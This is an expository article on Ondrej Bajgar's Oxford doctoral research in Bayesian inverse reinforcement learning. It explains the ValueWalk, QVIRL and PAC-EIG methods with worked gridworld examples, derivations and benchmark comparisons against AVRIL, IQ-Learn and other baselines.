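# Ondrej Bajgar's doctoral research on reward learning

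## Inferring what a person wants from what they do

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring a reward function from someone's behaviour. A reward function assigns a number to each action in each situation, and here it represents what the person wants. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes the reward function and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. Writing the function is often the hard part. For example, nobody can list in advance everything that makes for good driving, and a machine that optimises an incomplete list will pursue only an approximation of what its designers meant. The computer scientist Stuart Russell introduced IRL in 1998, though Rudolf Kalman had posed a closely related problem for control systems in 1964. In 2007 Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir gave IRL a Bayesian form, in which the answer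 is a probability distribution over reward functions.

Ondrej Bajgar's research at the University of Oxford belongs to the Bayesian branch and consists mainly of four papers. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Abate and colleagues, 2024) presented ValueWalk, a method for computing which reward functions fit a set of observations. It appeared at the 2024 Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence, and Bajgar's co-authors were Alessandro Abate and Maike Osborne of Oxford (Osborne appears as Michael A. Osborne on the earlier papers) and Konstantinos Gatsis of the University of Southampton. *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025), a workshop paper for the 2024 NeurIPS machine learning conference, examined which observations to ask a person for. Bajgar wrote it with Dewi Gould of the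 Alan Turing Institute, Oliver Newcombe and Jack Golden of Oxford, and the independent researchers Jonathon Liu and Rohan Mitta. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) added guarantees about the resulting behaviour. It appeared at the 2025 Reinforcement Learning Conference, with Gould, Liu, Abate, Gatsis and Osborne as co-authors. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026), presented at the same conference in August 2026, described QVIRL, a faster approximate method that also works on larger problems. The co-authors included Peter Tisnikar of Oxford and Gatsis, who had moved to Villanova University, and Bajgar gave a second affiliation, the Artificial Intelligence Center of the Czech Technical University in Prague.

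*Current members*, a page on Gatsis's website, lists Bajgar as an Oxford doctoral student from October 2021, working on "Learning for safety" under Gatsis, Abate and Osborne. According to the workshop paper's acknowledgements, he received support from Oxford's doctoral centre in Autonomous, Intelligent Machines and Systems, the university's Future of Humanity Institute, a UK research council, DeepMind and the Long-Term Future Fund, and held visiting positions at FAR.AI and at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI.

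The methods in all four papers learn from demonstrations, which are recorded sequences of situations and the actions an expert took in them. Chatbot training, by contrast, relies heavily on people comparing two outputs and picking the better one. Comparisons also work for IRL. In the PAC paper, Bajgar and colleagues judge that a comparison generally provides less information per question than a demonstration, but that it is a useful alternative when people find the task hard to demonstrate well.

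### Rewards, Q-values and imperfect experts

The papers describe the expert's surroundings as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities (the probabilities of moving to each next state after each action), a reward function, and a discount rate γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. In IRL, the learner knows all of this except the reward function and, in some versions, the transition probabilities.

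The three-by-three grid from the ValueWalk paper is a small example. The agent starts in the top left corner. The top right corner is an exit, which gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode. The top centre square, directly between them, is unsafe and gives a reward of −30. To simplify the arithmetic, we can assume that the other seven squares give no reward, that the agent collects the reward of each square it stands on, and that γ is 0.9.

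A policy specifies which action to take, or the probability of taking each action, in each state. Under the best policy here, the agent goes down from the start, along the middle row and up into the exit. It reaches the reward of 10 after four moves, so that reward is worth 10 × 0.9⁴, or about 6.56, from the starting square. If the agent moves right instead, its best option is then to carry on to the exit, for a total of −30 × 0.9 + 10 × 0.9² = −18.9. These totals are the Q-values of "down" and "right" in the starting square. In general, the Q-value Q(s,a) is the expected total discounted reward from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards.

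To learn anything from the expert's actions, one needs an assumption about how actions depend on Q-values. Bajgar and his co-authors use the standard one, the Boltzmann-rational expert, who picks better actions more often but not always:

P(a|s) = exp(βQ(s,a)) / Σ exp(βQ(s,a′)), where the sum runs over all the actions a′ available in s.

The rationality coefficient β measures how close to optimal the expert is. The ValueWalk paper writes it as α. At β = 0, the expert in the grid moves right as often as down. At β = 0.1, it moves down about 13 times as often as right, and at β = 1 it almost never moves right. As β goes to infinity, the expert becomes perfect. The formula uses the Q-values of optimal play, so the expert judges the future correctly and errs only in choosing an action. A learner can therefore outperform the expert, because the apprentice policy it adopts after inferring the reward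 can take the best action every time.

### Why behaviour does not settle the reward

Suppose an expert with β = 1 has two actions, with Q-values of 2 and 1. The formula gives choice probabilities of 73% and 27%. If the Q-values are 102 and 101, the probabilities are the same. Someone who watched this expert forever would learn that the first action's Q-value is higher by exactly 1, but not how high either value is.

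The general case follows from the ratio of two choice probabilities. Dividing one by the other and taking logarithms gives

ln [P(a|s) / P(b|s)] = β(Q(s,a) − Q(s,b)).

If β is known, unlimited demonstrations therefore reveal all the differences between Q-values within a state, but nothing else about the Q-values. Adding a number Φ(s) to the Q-value of every action in state s doesn't change behaviour, because the factor exp(βΦ(s)) appears in both the numerator and the denominator of the Boltzmann formula and cancels. This number can be different for each state.

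The reward does change. The Bellman equation, which links rewards to Q-values, says that an action's reward is its Q-value minus the discounted value of wherever it leads:

R(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γE[max Q(s′,a′)].

Here s′ is the next state, E averages over the possible next states, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. Putting Q + Φ in place of Q raises the first term by Φ(s) and the maximum by Φ(s′), which gives a new reward function

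R′(s,a) = R(s,a) + Φ(s) − γE[Φ(s′)].

Every choice of Φ produces a valid candidate reward function, because in a discounted process each set of optimal Q-values corresponds to exactly one reward function. Reinforcement learning researchers call this change potential-based shaping. The agent loses a discounted Φ(s) when it enters state s and gains Φ(s) when it leaves, so the two cancel. With n states and k actions, there are nk rewards to find, and n degrees of freedom remain however many demonstrations the learner sees.

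A reward function is identifiable from a given kind of data if unlimited data of that kind would single it out. Demonstrations from a Boltzmann-rational expert don't single out one reward function, but those from a flawless expert leave even more open. A flawless expert always takes the better action, whether it is better by 1 or by 100, so the expert's choices don't reveal the size of the difference. In the PAC paper, Bajgar and colleagues criticize earlier theory for assuming perfect experts, because the assumption is strong and also hinders identifiability. A Boltzmann-rational expert's mistakes help reveal the size of the difference, provided the learner knows β. Otherwise the scale of the reward is lost too, because a person with doubled rewards and half the β behaves identically.

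Requiring the reward to depend only on the square, and not on the action, rules out most choices of Φ but not all of them. If Φ is −12 everywhere in the grid, the reward for an ordinary square changes by −12 + 0.9 × 12, which is −1.2. The exit has no next state, so its reward changes by the full −12. The reward is then −2 at the exit, −31.2 at the unsafe square and −1.2 everywhere else. An expert with these rewards takes the same route with the same slips, because wandering forever gives a total of −12, which is worse than leaving.

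Bajgar and colleagues found something very similar when they ran ValueWalk on 50 steps of demonstrations in their grid. For most squares, the inferred rewards clustered around the true values. For the exit, both positive and mildly negative rewards fitted the data, since the expert may go there because the exit is good or because everywhere else is bad. As the derivation predicts, the exit's reward was negative only in samples where other squares' rewards were negative too.

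More data does reduce a separate source of uncertainty, which is having too few demonstrations. In the earlier example, the expert chooses between actions with Q-values of 2 and 1. If the learner sees ten choices, split seven to three, it estimates the gap as 0.85 with a standard error of about 0.7, so even the sign is uncertain. After a thousand choices, the standard error falls to about 0.07. But the extra choices don't help the learner tell whether the Q-values are 2 and 1 or 102 and 101.

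The ambiguity from Φ is harmless if the apprentice acts in the same world as the expert, since the same actions are best under every candidate reward. It starts to matter when the world changes. For example, the starting square might gain a door that ends the episode at once and gives no reward. Under the original rewards, the walk to the exit is worth 6.56, so the agent should ignore the door. Under the alternative rewards, the walk is worth 6.56 − 12 = −5.44, so the agent should take the door. A demonstration in the world with the door would be a different kind of data, and would help to tell the two sets of rewards apart.

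### A distribution over rewards

Some IRL methods deal with the ambiguity by adopting a rule for picking one reward function from those that fit; maximum margin and maximum entropy are the best known. Bayesian IRL keeps all the candidates and weighs them. It starts from a prior, p(r), which gives a probability to each possible reward function r before any demonstrations D come in. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior:

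p(r|D) = p(D|r) p(r) / p(D).

The likelihood p(D|r) is how probable the demonstrations would be if r were the true reward. To compute it, one finds the Q-values for r and multiplies together the Boltzmann probabilities of the expert's actions. The full probability of the demonstrations also includes the probabilities of moving between states, but these are the same for every r and cancel. The denominator p(D) only makes the posterior probabilities add up to one. Nobody can calculate the posterior exactly except in a few special cases, and much of the work in ValueWalk and QVIRL is on approximating it.

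Two reward functions that differ by a Φ have equal likelihoods, so only the prior can make one more probable than the other. For their grid, Bajgar and colleagues used a prior in which each square's reward is drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 10. Under that prior, the lower-reward version of the example (exit −2, unsafe square −31.2, the rest −1.2) is about 6% more probable than the original (10, −30 and 0), because its rewards are slightly closer to zero overall. No number of demonstrations in that grid would change this ratio. The Bayesian method therefore exposes the ambiguity without removing it, and any resolution depends on the prior, which was chosen here for convenience.

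The choice at the door shows the advantage of keeping several candidate rewards over a single best guess. Suppose that these two reward functions are the only candidates. A learner that keeps just the more probable one will take the door. A learner that keeps both, and weighs the 6.56 against the −5.44, finds that walking to the exit is worth about 0.4 on average, slightly more than the zero it would get for leaving. It can also tell that the decision is close and that a mistake either way would lose a lot of reward. A cautious designer might want it to take the door regardless, or to ask the person first. Bajgar and colleagues name these two uses in the QVIRL paper: policies that do well across all the rewards that remain plausible, and active learning, in which the learner gathers data where its uncertainty matters.

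The QVIRL paper notes that real-world applications of IRL, such as route-finding in Google Maps and driving in heavy traffic, generally learn a point estimate, meaning a single reward function with no measure of uncertainty. This is reasonable when demonstrations are plentiful and the apprentice faces the same situations as the experts. It is harder to defend for the rare and dangerous situations in which reliability matters most, because ordinary demonstrations may contain few of them.

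### Russell's three principles

The three papers after ValueWalk all open with the principles for developing beneficial AI that Russell proposed in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*: the machine's only objective is to realise human preferences, it is initially uncertain what those preferences are, and the ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour.

In the workshop paper, Bajgar and colleagues call apprenticeship learning by Bayesian IRL "a possible operationalization of these principles", and the later papers repeat this almost word for word. An unknown reward function represents the human's preferences, and the machine's objective is to find an apprentice policy that performs well under it. The prior represents the machine's initial uncertainty about the reward. The demonstrations are examples of human behaviour, and the method uses the Boltzmann formula to treat them as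 evidence about the reward.

"Possible" is the right word, because each step narrows what Russell wrote. Human preferences become one expert's reward function for one task, with the states and actions specified in advance. Human behaviour becomes demonstrations, though Russell's sense would also cover what people say, choose and correct. His second principle, that the machine should be uncertain at the start, is narrowed the least, and the mathematics strengthens it in one respect. A learner that applies Bayes' rule to demonstrations from a single environment has reason to stay uncertain about some of the reward however long it watches. In the grid, that remaining uncertainty determines whether it should use the door.

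## Estimating which rewards fit the demonstrations

Since nobody can write down the posterior exactly, most Bayesian IRL methods draw a large sample of reward functions from it, in which the more probable kinds appear more often. The standard tool is Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a random walk through the possible reward functions. At each step, the algorithm proposes a new candidate and compares its posterior probability with that of the current one. In the simplest versions, it always moves to a more probable candidate, and it moves to one that is half as probable half of the time. Over a long run, the walk visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability. The algorithm uses only the ratio of the two probabilities, so it never has to compute the denominator p(D).

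The prior is defined over rewards, but the likelihood depends on Q-values, so to score a candidate reward function, the algorithm has to find its Q-values, which means working out the best behaviour in every state. PolicyWalk, the sampler that Ramachandran and Amir introduced in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* in 2007, reduces this work by keeping track of the best policy for the current reward function. If that policy is still the best one for the next candidate, finding the new Q-values takes only linear algebra. Otherwise, a few steps of replanning from the old policy are usually enough.

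The shortcut works in worlds small enough that every state can be listed. In larger worlds, a neural network has to estimate the Q-values. *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Chan and van der Schaar, 2021) points out that training such a network for a single reward function can take hours, and a sampler would have to repeat the training thousands of times.

### Proposing Q-values instead of rewards

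In ValueWalk, Bajgar and colleagues reverse the calculation of Q-values from rewards. The algorithm proposes Q-values and then uses the Bellman equation, R(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γE[max Q(s′,a′)], to compute the rewards that would produce them. Suppose an action has a Q-value of 10 and leads to a state where the best Q-value is 8. With γ = 0.9, the reward is 10 − 0.9 × 8 = 2.8. If we started from the reward of 2.8 instead, we would have to work out the 8, which depends on later rewards and the best later choices. Because Q-values and reward functions correspond one to one, the algorithm can explore the possible reward functions by exploring the possible Q-values.

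In a finite world with known transition probabilities, each step goes as follows:

1. Propose a Q-value for every action in every state.
2. Compute the corresponding rewards from the Bellman equation.
3. Find the prior probability density of those rewards, and multiply it by a correction factor.
4. Put the Q-values into the Boltzmann formula to get the likelihood of the demonstrations.
5. Multiply the results of steps 3 and 4, and use the product to accept or reject the Q-values and rewards together.

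The correction accounts for the difference in scale between Q-values and rewards. In a world with one state and one action, which is to stay, the Q-value is ten times the reward when γ = 0.9. A Q-value interval of width 10 therefore corresponds to a reward interval of width 1, and the prior density per unit of Q-value is a tenth of the density per unit of reward. In a larger world, the factor is the determinant of the matrix I − γP̄, where I is the identity matrix and P̄ contains the probabilities of moving from each state-action pair to the next under the best policy. The determinant changes only when the best policy does, so the algorithm can store it between steps. Bajgar and colleagues found that leaving out the correction did not significantly change the samples in practice.

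ValueWalk also has a better way of choosing proposals. PolicyWalk moves to a random neighbouring point on a fine grid of reward values, so successive samples are very similar. If it made larger random jumps, it would reject most of its proposals. ValueWalk instead uses Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), which treats the current point like a ball on a landscape whose valleys are the probable regions, gives the ball a random push and follows its path. The ball can travel a long way and still end up somewhere probable. Following the path requires the slope of the landscape, which is easy to calculate from Q-values once a smooth approximation replaces the maximum in the Bellman equation. Bajgar and colleagues proved that if the Q-values are valid samples from their posterior, the rewards computed alongside them are valid samples from the reward posterior.

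They compared the methods' speed on three sizes of the grid from the previous section. They measured the time per effective sample, the time needed to gain as much information as one independent draw would give, because successive MCMC samples resemble one another. To separate the effects of the two improvements, they also built a version of PolicyWalk that uses HMC.

| States | PolicyWalk | PolicyWalk with HMC | ValueWalk |
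|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.86 s | 0.80 s | 0.20 s |
| 36 | 9.00 s | 4.18 s | 0.71 s |
| 144 | 246.43 s | 18.44 s | 0.77 s |

On 144 states, HMC makes PolicyWalk about 13 times faster, and proposing Q-values makes it a further 24 times faster. On the smallest grid, HMC alone hardly helps. The extra speed did not reduce accuracy on the nine-state grid, where statistical tests showed no significant difference between the samples from PolicyWalk and ValueWalk for any of the nine rewards.

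The reversal requires the same number of rewards and values. If the reward depends only on the state, for example, ValueWalk has to sample one value per state instead of one per action. This requirement probably explains why, in the 2025 PAC paper, Bajgar and colleagues used ValueWalk on grids with a separate random reward in every state but went back to PolicyWalk on a grid with more structure.

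### The faster rival

Chan and van der Schaar had avoided the bottleneck in a different way in 2021. Their method, AVRIL (Approximate Variational Reward Imitation Learning), uses variational inference. It takes a simple family of distributions, such as Gaussians, and adjusts the parameters to match the posterior as closely as possible, instead of drawing samples from it. This turns inference into an optimisation problem, which neural networks handle well.

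AVRIL trains two networks together. One outputs a mean and a variance for each reward, and the other outputs a single Q-value for each action. A penalty, weighted by λ, pushes the first network to give high probability to the rewards that the Q-values imply. Chan and van der Schaar themselves called this joint training "theoretically suspect", because a set of Q-values belongs to one reward function and can't reflect a distribution of them. But AVRIL needs no repeated planning and no access to the environment. They applied it to intensive-care records, where it learned to predict when doctors would put patients on a ventilator or give them antibiotics. *MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) extended AVRIL to learn from demonstrations, comparisons, ratings and emergency stops together.

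In the ValueWalk paper, Bajgar and colleagues compared the two methods on three simulated control tasks that Chan and van der Schaar had used: balancing a pole on a cart, swinging up a double pendulum, and landing a spacecraft (Lunar Lander). These tasks have continuous states, so nobody can list a Q-value for each one. ValueWalk instead samples the weights of a small neural network that outputs Q-values, and computes rewards only for the transitions in the demonstrations.

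With 15 demonstrations, both methods performed close to expert level, and ValueWalk reached that level with fewer. Bajgar and colleagues suggest that ValueWalk does better with little data because it tracks the uncertainty in the Q-values. Their results for predicting the expert's actions on unseen demonstrations support this. On Lunar Lander, after training on one demonstration, AVRIL gave the expert's actions a typical probability of about 1 in 20,000, whereas guessing at random among the four available actions would have given them 1 in 4.

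However, ValueWalk took between 2 and 19 hours to train on a graphics processor, while AVRIL, which did not give reliable uncertainty estimates, took 1 to 5 minutes. Bajgar and colleagues argued that a slow method that samples from the true posterior would still be valuable for checking faster approximations.

### QVIRL: a distribution over Q-values

QVIRL combines AVRIL's variational inference with ValueWalk's method of computing rewards from Q-values instead of Q-values from rewards. Bajgar and colleagues built it around a distribution over Q-values, whereas AVRIL uses a single estimate of them.

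A neural network takes in a state and an action, and outputs a mean and a standard deviation for the Q-value, along with a short list of numbers called an embedding. The closer the embeddings of two state-action pairs are, the more strongly QVIRL correlates their Q-values. These outputs define a joint Gaussian distribution over any set of Q-values.

The correlations matter because demonstrations reveal the differences between Q-values within a state but not their overall level. If two actions have Q-values with standard deviations of 5 and a correlation of 0.98, the difference between them has a standard deviation of only 1. In a model without correlations it would be about 7, so the model couldn't represent a learner that is sure which action is better but unsure how good either one is.

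Second, QVIRL derives a distribution over rewards from the Bellman equation. The maximum in this equation is an obstacle because the larger of two Gaussian variables is not itself Gaussian. QVIRL uses Charles Clark's 1961 method, which calculates the exact mean and variance of the larger of two Gaussian variables, treats the result as Gaussian, and repeats this with the next variable. In the earlier example, suppose the next state has two actions whose Q-values are independent, each with a mean of 8 and a standard deviation of 1. At least one of them is probably above 8, and the mean of the larger is about 8.56. The expected reward is therefore 10 − 0.9 × 8.56, or about 2.3, instead of 2.8. Bajgar and colleagues also tried using the action with the highest mean, which would give 2.8 here. They found that this worked well in most cases and recommend starting with it when reimplementing the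 method.

Third, QVIRL needs the probability of the expert's actions, averaged over all the Q-values that remain possible. This average has no known exact formula, so QVIRL uses an approximation:

P(a|s) ≈ 1 / Σ exp(−β(μₐ − μₐ′) / √(1 + 3β²v/π²)).

The sum runs over all the actions a′, μₐ and μₐ′ are the mean Q-values of actions a and a′, and v is the variance of the difference between their Q-values. If v is zero, this is the ordinary Boltzmann formula. As v grows, the probabilities move towards an even split. In the previous section's example, the better action has a 73% chance with Q-values of 2 and 1. That chance falls to about 63% if 2 and 1 are the mean Q-values and the difference between the Q-values has a standard deviation of 3. In tests with two actions, the formula came reasonably close to a simulation with 10,000 samples, though it was less accurate when the Q-values were less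 correlated.

Finally, training minimises a loss with two terms:

loss = −Σ log P(a|s) + KL(q(R) ‖ p(R)).

The first term is large when the expert's actions look improbable. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the inferred reward distribution q(R) has moved from the prior p(R). QVIRL's loss differs slightly from the standard variational loss because it takes the logarithm of the average likelihood over the possible Q-values, rather than averaging the logarithm. Training therefore doesn't aim at exactly the Gaussian closest to the posterior, and experiments are needed to show whether the result is close enough.

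### Tests against the true posterior

Bajgar and colleagues used ValueWalk as the reference for such an experiment. They generated 100 random eight-by-eight grids and gave each method five demonstrations of five steps, which covered at most 25 of the 64 squares. They helped AVRIL by giving it the transition probabilities, which the original version doesn't use, and by choosing its λ to match ValueWalk as closely as possible on ten other grids. They scaled the returns so that a random policy scores 0 and the best possible policy scores 100.

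| | ValueWalk | QVIRL | AVRIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| True rewards inside the 90% interval | 88.8% | 90.1% | 52.1% |
| Distance from ValueWalk's reward posterior | 0 | 0.486 | 1.704 |
| Return of the apprentice policy | 75.4 | 70.8 | −22.2 |
| Return of a risk-averse apprentice policy | 75.8 | 66.9 | 36.7 |

A 90% interval should contain the true reward 90% of the time. QVIRL's intervals did, while AVRIL's missed it nearly half the time and so were far too narrow. This test shows that AVRIL is overconfident, but it is weaker evidence that QVIRL is good. The true rewards came from the distribution that the methods used as their prior, so a method that ignored the demonstrations would also score 90%. The second row is more informative because it measures how far, on average, probability would have to move to turn each method's reward distribution into ValueWalk's. QVIRL's distance is less than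 a third of AVRIL's.

QVIRL's apprentice also came close to ValueWalk's, while AVRIL's did worse than acting at random. The two fast methods were more alike when Bajgar and colleagues compared their predictions of the expert's actions with ValueWalk's. On average, QVIRL put about 21% of its probability on different actions from ValueWalk, and AVRIL put 25%. QVIRL's uncertainty is about the right size overall, but its predictions for individual squares can still be noticeably off.

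### Caution about an unknown tile

A smaller example in the QVIRL paper shows how an apprentice can use this uncertainty. In a grid with its exit in the top right corner, the rewards are known almost exactly, except for that of the middle tile on the right-hand side, whose prior has a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 10. The learner gets one demonstration, which would make sense whether or not the tile was worth crossing. The apprentice then starts in the bottom right corner, directly below the unknown tile. It can take the short way to the exit, up across the tile, or go left and around it.

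If the apprentice uses the average reward under QVIRL's posterior, crossing has a Q-value of 8.0 and going around has 5.2, so the apprentice crosses. Bajgar and colleagues then tried a cautious rule, which subtracts two standard deviations from each reward before planning. The Q-value of crossing falls to 2.7, and the apprentice goes around.

Risk-averse policies helped less in the 100 random grids, where they maximised the average return over the worst 10% of cases in each method's own posterior. When Bajgar and colleagues evaluated the results with ValueWalk's samples, the risk-averse policy raised QVIRL's worst-case score from 49.0 to 49.7, well within the margin of error, and ValueWalk's from 59.9 to 62.1. Bajgar and colleagues take the gap between the two methods as a sign that QVIRL captures the extremes of the posterior less well than its average.

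The Gaussian form is a plausible reason. ValueWalk's samples from the original nine-square grid are visibly not Gaussian. The distribution for the unsafe square is lopsided, and some pairs of rewards have a sharp boundary that the samples never cross. In a similar grid, QVIRL's distributions over values matched ValueWalk's well, but its distributions over rewards matched only roughly, in mean and variance. A risk-averse policy depends on the low end of the distribution, where a Gaussian can be wrong even if its mean and variance are right. Bajgar and colleagues mention transformations that would allow lopsided distributions, but their experiments use the plain Gaussian.

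### From grids to video games

QVIRL's main advantage over ValueWalk is that it scales to larger problems. Bajgar and colleagues tested it on Lunar Lander and on Highway, a simulation of driving in multi-lane traffic. They compared it with AVRIL, with behavioural cloning (learning to copy the expert's actions directly) and with IQ-Learn, a strong imitation method that learns a single set of Q-values. QVIRL reached expert-like performance with fewer demonstrations, and its results varied less between runs, but all the methods reached expert level when given 15 demonstrations on Lunar Lander and three on Highway. Training QVIRL took between 2 and 15 minutes per run on one processor core, much closer to AVRIL's speed than to ValueWalk's.

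They also trained QVIRL on two Atari games, Pong and Space Invaders, from raw pixels and 20 demonstrations per game. No Bayesian IRL method had done this before. On Space Invaders, QVIRL scored 701 points on average, against 740 for IQ-Learn, 658 for AVRIL and 597 for behavioural cloning. The gap between QVIRL and IQ-Learn is within the margin of error. On Pong, QVIRL scored 19.7 and IQ-Learn 20.0, while AVRIL averaged −5.2 and varied widely between runs. QVIRL roughly matches IQ-Learn, a leading method, and also provides a posterior, which IQ-Learn does not. This posterior can guide the choice of further demonstrations. In both games, QVIRL also gave higher probability to the expert's actions on unseen demonstrations than the other methods did.

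These results show that QVIRL can learn good behaviour from pixels, but they provide less evidence about its uncertainty. ValueWalk can't produce a reference posterior for an Atari game, so the direct evidence that QVIRL's reward intervals are the right width comes from the small grids. The prior also takes more work in the games, where Bajgar and colleagues built it from several measures of how similar two screens look and weighted these measures separately for each game. In all the tests above with fixed demonstrations, they gave QVIRL the β that had generated the demonstrations; they tested wrong values separately.

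In a finite world, Bayes' rule determines how to balance the two terms of the loss. In a continuous one, QVIRL can compare the rewards with the prior only at a sample of states, so someone again has to choose a weight. Bajgar and colleagues multiply the second term by this weight, which they too call λ. A larger λ keeps the answer closer to the prior and so generally leaves more uncertainty.

This is hard to reconcile with their criticism of AVRIL. In a nine-square grid, they found that raising AVRIL's λ from 0.2 to 0.5 shrank its uncertainty to almost nothing in eight of the squares, while lowering it to 0.1 essentially returned the prior. They object that Chan and van der Schaar gave no guidance on choosing λ, and write that QVIRL "has no such hyperparameter". That is true in the narrow sense that QVIRL has no penalty tying rewards to Q-values, since it calculates one from the other. They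 also report that QVIRL is robust to the weighting of its two terms. But on Lunar Lander, Highway and the Atari games, the width of its posterior still depends partly on a λ that does not come from Bayes' rule.

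## Choosing which demonstrations to ask for

The expert's time limits how many demonstrations a learner can collect, so in active IRL the learner chooses the situations in which it sees the expert act. Manuel Lopes and colleagues introduced the idea in 2009. In the version that Bajgar and colleagues study, the learner picks a starting state, the expert gives a demonstration from there, and a Bayesian IRL method updates the posterior. The learner uses the new posterior to pick the next starting state, and continues until its budget runs out.

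The learner picks a starting state using an acquisition function, which scores each possible state by how useful a demonstration from it would be. Most earlier methods asked the expert for a single action in an isolated state. In the workshop paper, Bajgar and colleagues argue that this is awkward for tasks like driving, where a person would find it more natural to drive for a while in a simulator than to label many unrelated snapshots. Their scores therefore apply to whole demonstrations, also called trajectories.

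Which demonstrations are useful depends on the aim. Some researchers want the reward function itself, for example to understand what motivates mice in a maze. Others want an apprentice policy that performs well. A demonstration that helps with one aim usually helps with the other, but not always. Suppose one action is worth either 5 or 7 and the only alternative is worth 1. Finding out whether the first action is worth 5 or 7 would reveal more about the reward function but wouldn't improve the apprentice policy, because that action is better either way.

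### Uncertainty that a demonstration can reduce

One approach is to ask for demonstrations where the expert's behaviour is hardest to predict. In 2023, Sehee Kweon, Himchan Hwang and Frank Park proposed scoring whole trajectories by adding up the entropy of the expert's predicted actions along the way. Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is. It is zero if one action is certain and highest if all actions are equally likely.

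Bajgar and colleagues built a six-by-six grid in which this score fails completely. The grid has a goal worth 100, ordinary squares worth −1, and three kinds of obstacle (mud, water and lava) whose rewards the learner has to infer. In the bottom left corner is a "jail" that the agent can enter but never leave. All five actions have the same result there, so a Boltzmann-rational expert is equally likely to choose any of them. The action entropy in the jail is therefore as high as possible, however many demonstrations the learner sees. As a result, the learner always asks for a demonstration from the jail and learns nothing about the obstacles.

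The problem is that action entropy mixes the learner's ignorance with the expert's own randomness. Expected information gain (EIG) separates them:

EIG(s₀) = E[log p(τ|r,s₀) − log p(τ|s₀)].

Here τ is a trajectory that starts in s₀. The average is over reward functions r from the posterior and over the trajectories that an expert with each reward would produce. The EIG equals the entropy of the predicted trajectory minus the average entropy that would remain if the learner knew the reward. In the jail the two entropies are equal, so the EIG is zero. Suppose instead that two reward functions are equally probable, and that the expert would go left 90% of the time under one and 10% of the time under the other. The prediction is then an even split, with an entropy of 1 bit. If the learner knew the reward, 0.47 bits would remain, so watching one choice should provide about 0.53 bits of information.

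The original score from Lopes and colleagues, which measures the learner's uncertainty about the expert's action probabilities, has a related fault. In the earlier example, with β = 2, the score is 1 bit because the two possible rewards, 5 and 7, imply different probabilities. But the expert would choose the worse action only about once in 3,000 times under one reward and once in 160,000 under the other, so a demonstration would almost never tell them apart. In their 2025 PAC paper, Bajgar and colleagues compare this state with one in which the learner is uncertain which action is better. The second state scores only 0.86 bits, so the learner requests a demonstration from the first.

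To estimate the EIG, the learner draws reward functions from the posterior and simulates an expert for each one. It then compares the probability of each simulated trajectory under its own reward with the average probability under all the sampled rewards. Running equally many simulations from every starting state is wasteful, so Bajgar and colleagues used Bayesian optimisation to run more from states that might still have the highest EIG. Without it, they needed about twice as many simulated trajectories to get equally good results.

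They tested the method on the jail grid and on seven-by-seven grids with random rewards. In both, it reduced uncertainty about the reward faster than random questions or the entropy-based scores did, and it produced better apprentices. Asking for a whole trajectory was much better than asking for one action. However, trajectories averaged about nine steps, and the same number of separately chosen actions generally taught the learner more than one trajectory did. So the better kind of question depends on how much more effort it takes to provide a trajectory than a single action.

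### Uncertainty that matters to the apprentice

The workshop paper's score, called Reward-EIG in the PAC paper, suits the first aim, learning the reward. For the second aim, the relevant measure is regret, the expected reward the apprentice's policy loses compared with the best policy.

Brown, Cui and Niekum (2019), in *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, had already proposed a score based on regret, called ActiveVaR. For each starting state, it calculates the apprentice's regret under every reward function sampled from the posterior and takes a high percentile, such as the 95th, as the value-at-risk. The learner asks about the state with the highest value-at-risk, and stops once the value is below a chosen threshold for every starting state. In one of their tests, ActiveVaR took 0.01 seconds to choose a question, compared with 866 seconds for an earlier method based on information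 gain, although the slower method learned more per question.

ActiveVaR's weakness is that it attributes a loss to the starting state even when the mistake comes later. Bajgar and colleagues show this with a two-state example. In the first state, one action gives a reward of +2 and the other −2, and both lead to the second state. In the second, one action gives +10 and the other −10, and both end the episode. The learner knows the sizes of the rewards but not which action gives which. Episodes are equally likely to start in either state, and the discount factor γ is 0.9.

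An apprentice that chooses wrongly in both states loses 4 + 0.9 × 20 = 22 starting from the first state and 20 starting from the second, so ActiveVaR asks about the first. The answer cuts the average regret from 10.5 to 9.5, while an answer about the second state would cut it to 1. (The paper gives the risk scores as average losses, 11 and 10, but the order is the same. It also prints the starting regret as 6 + 10γ, although its terms add up to 6 + 5γ.) The objection applies only to questions about single actions, because a full trajectory from the first state would pass through the second and answer both questions.

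Replacing value-at-risk with the expected information about total regret doesn't work either. Suppose the apprentice can take a safe action with a return of 0 or one of two risky actions with returns of +50 and −100, but doesn't know which risky action is which. Each has an expected return of −25, so the apprentice takes the safe action. Its regret is then 50 whichever risky action is the good one. Because the regret is already certain, a demonstration can't provide any information about it and scores zero, even though a single demonstration could raise the apprentice's return from 0 to 50.

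PAC-EIG solves both problems by using immediate regret, which is the loss from taking the apprentice's action once and acting optimally afterwards. Bajgar and colleagues calculate it separately against each alternative action a:

R(s,a) = max{0, Q(s,a) − Q(s,π(s))},

where π(s) is the apprentice's action in state s. In the last example, the safe action's immediate regret against each gamble is either 50 or 0, and the learner doesn't know which. A demonstration therefore has something to reveal.

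The aim is a policy that is probably approximately correct (PAC), which means that its regret is below ε with probability at least 1 − δ under the learner's posterior. PAC-EIG sorts each immediate regret into one of three classes:

- correct, if R(s,a) = 0;
- approximately correct, if R(s,a) is above 0 but below (1 − γ)ε;
- not correct, if R(s,a) is (1 − γ)ε or more.

The factor 1 − γ is there because small losses add up. With γ = 0.9, losing 0.01 at every step gives a total loss of 0.1. PAC-EIG is the information that a trajectory from s₀ is expected to provide about all of these classes jointly.

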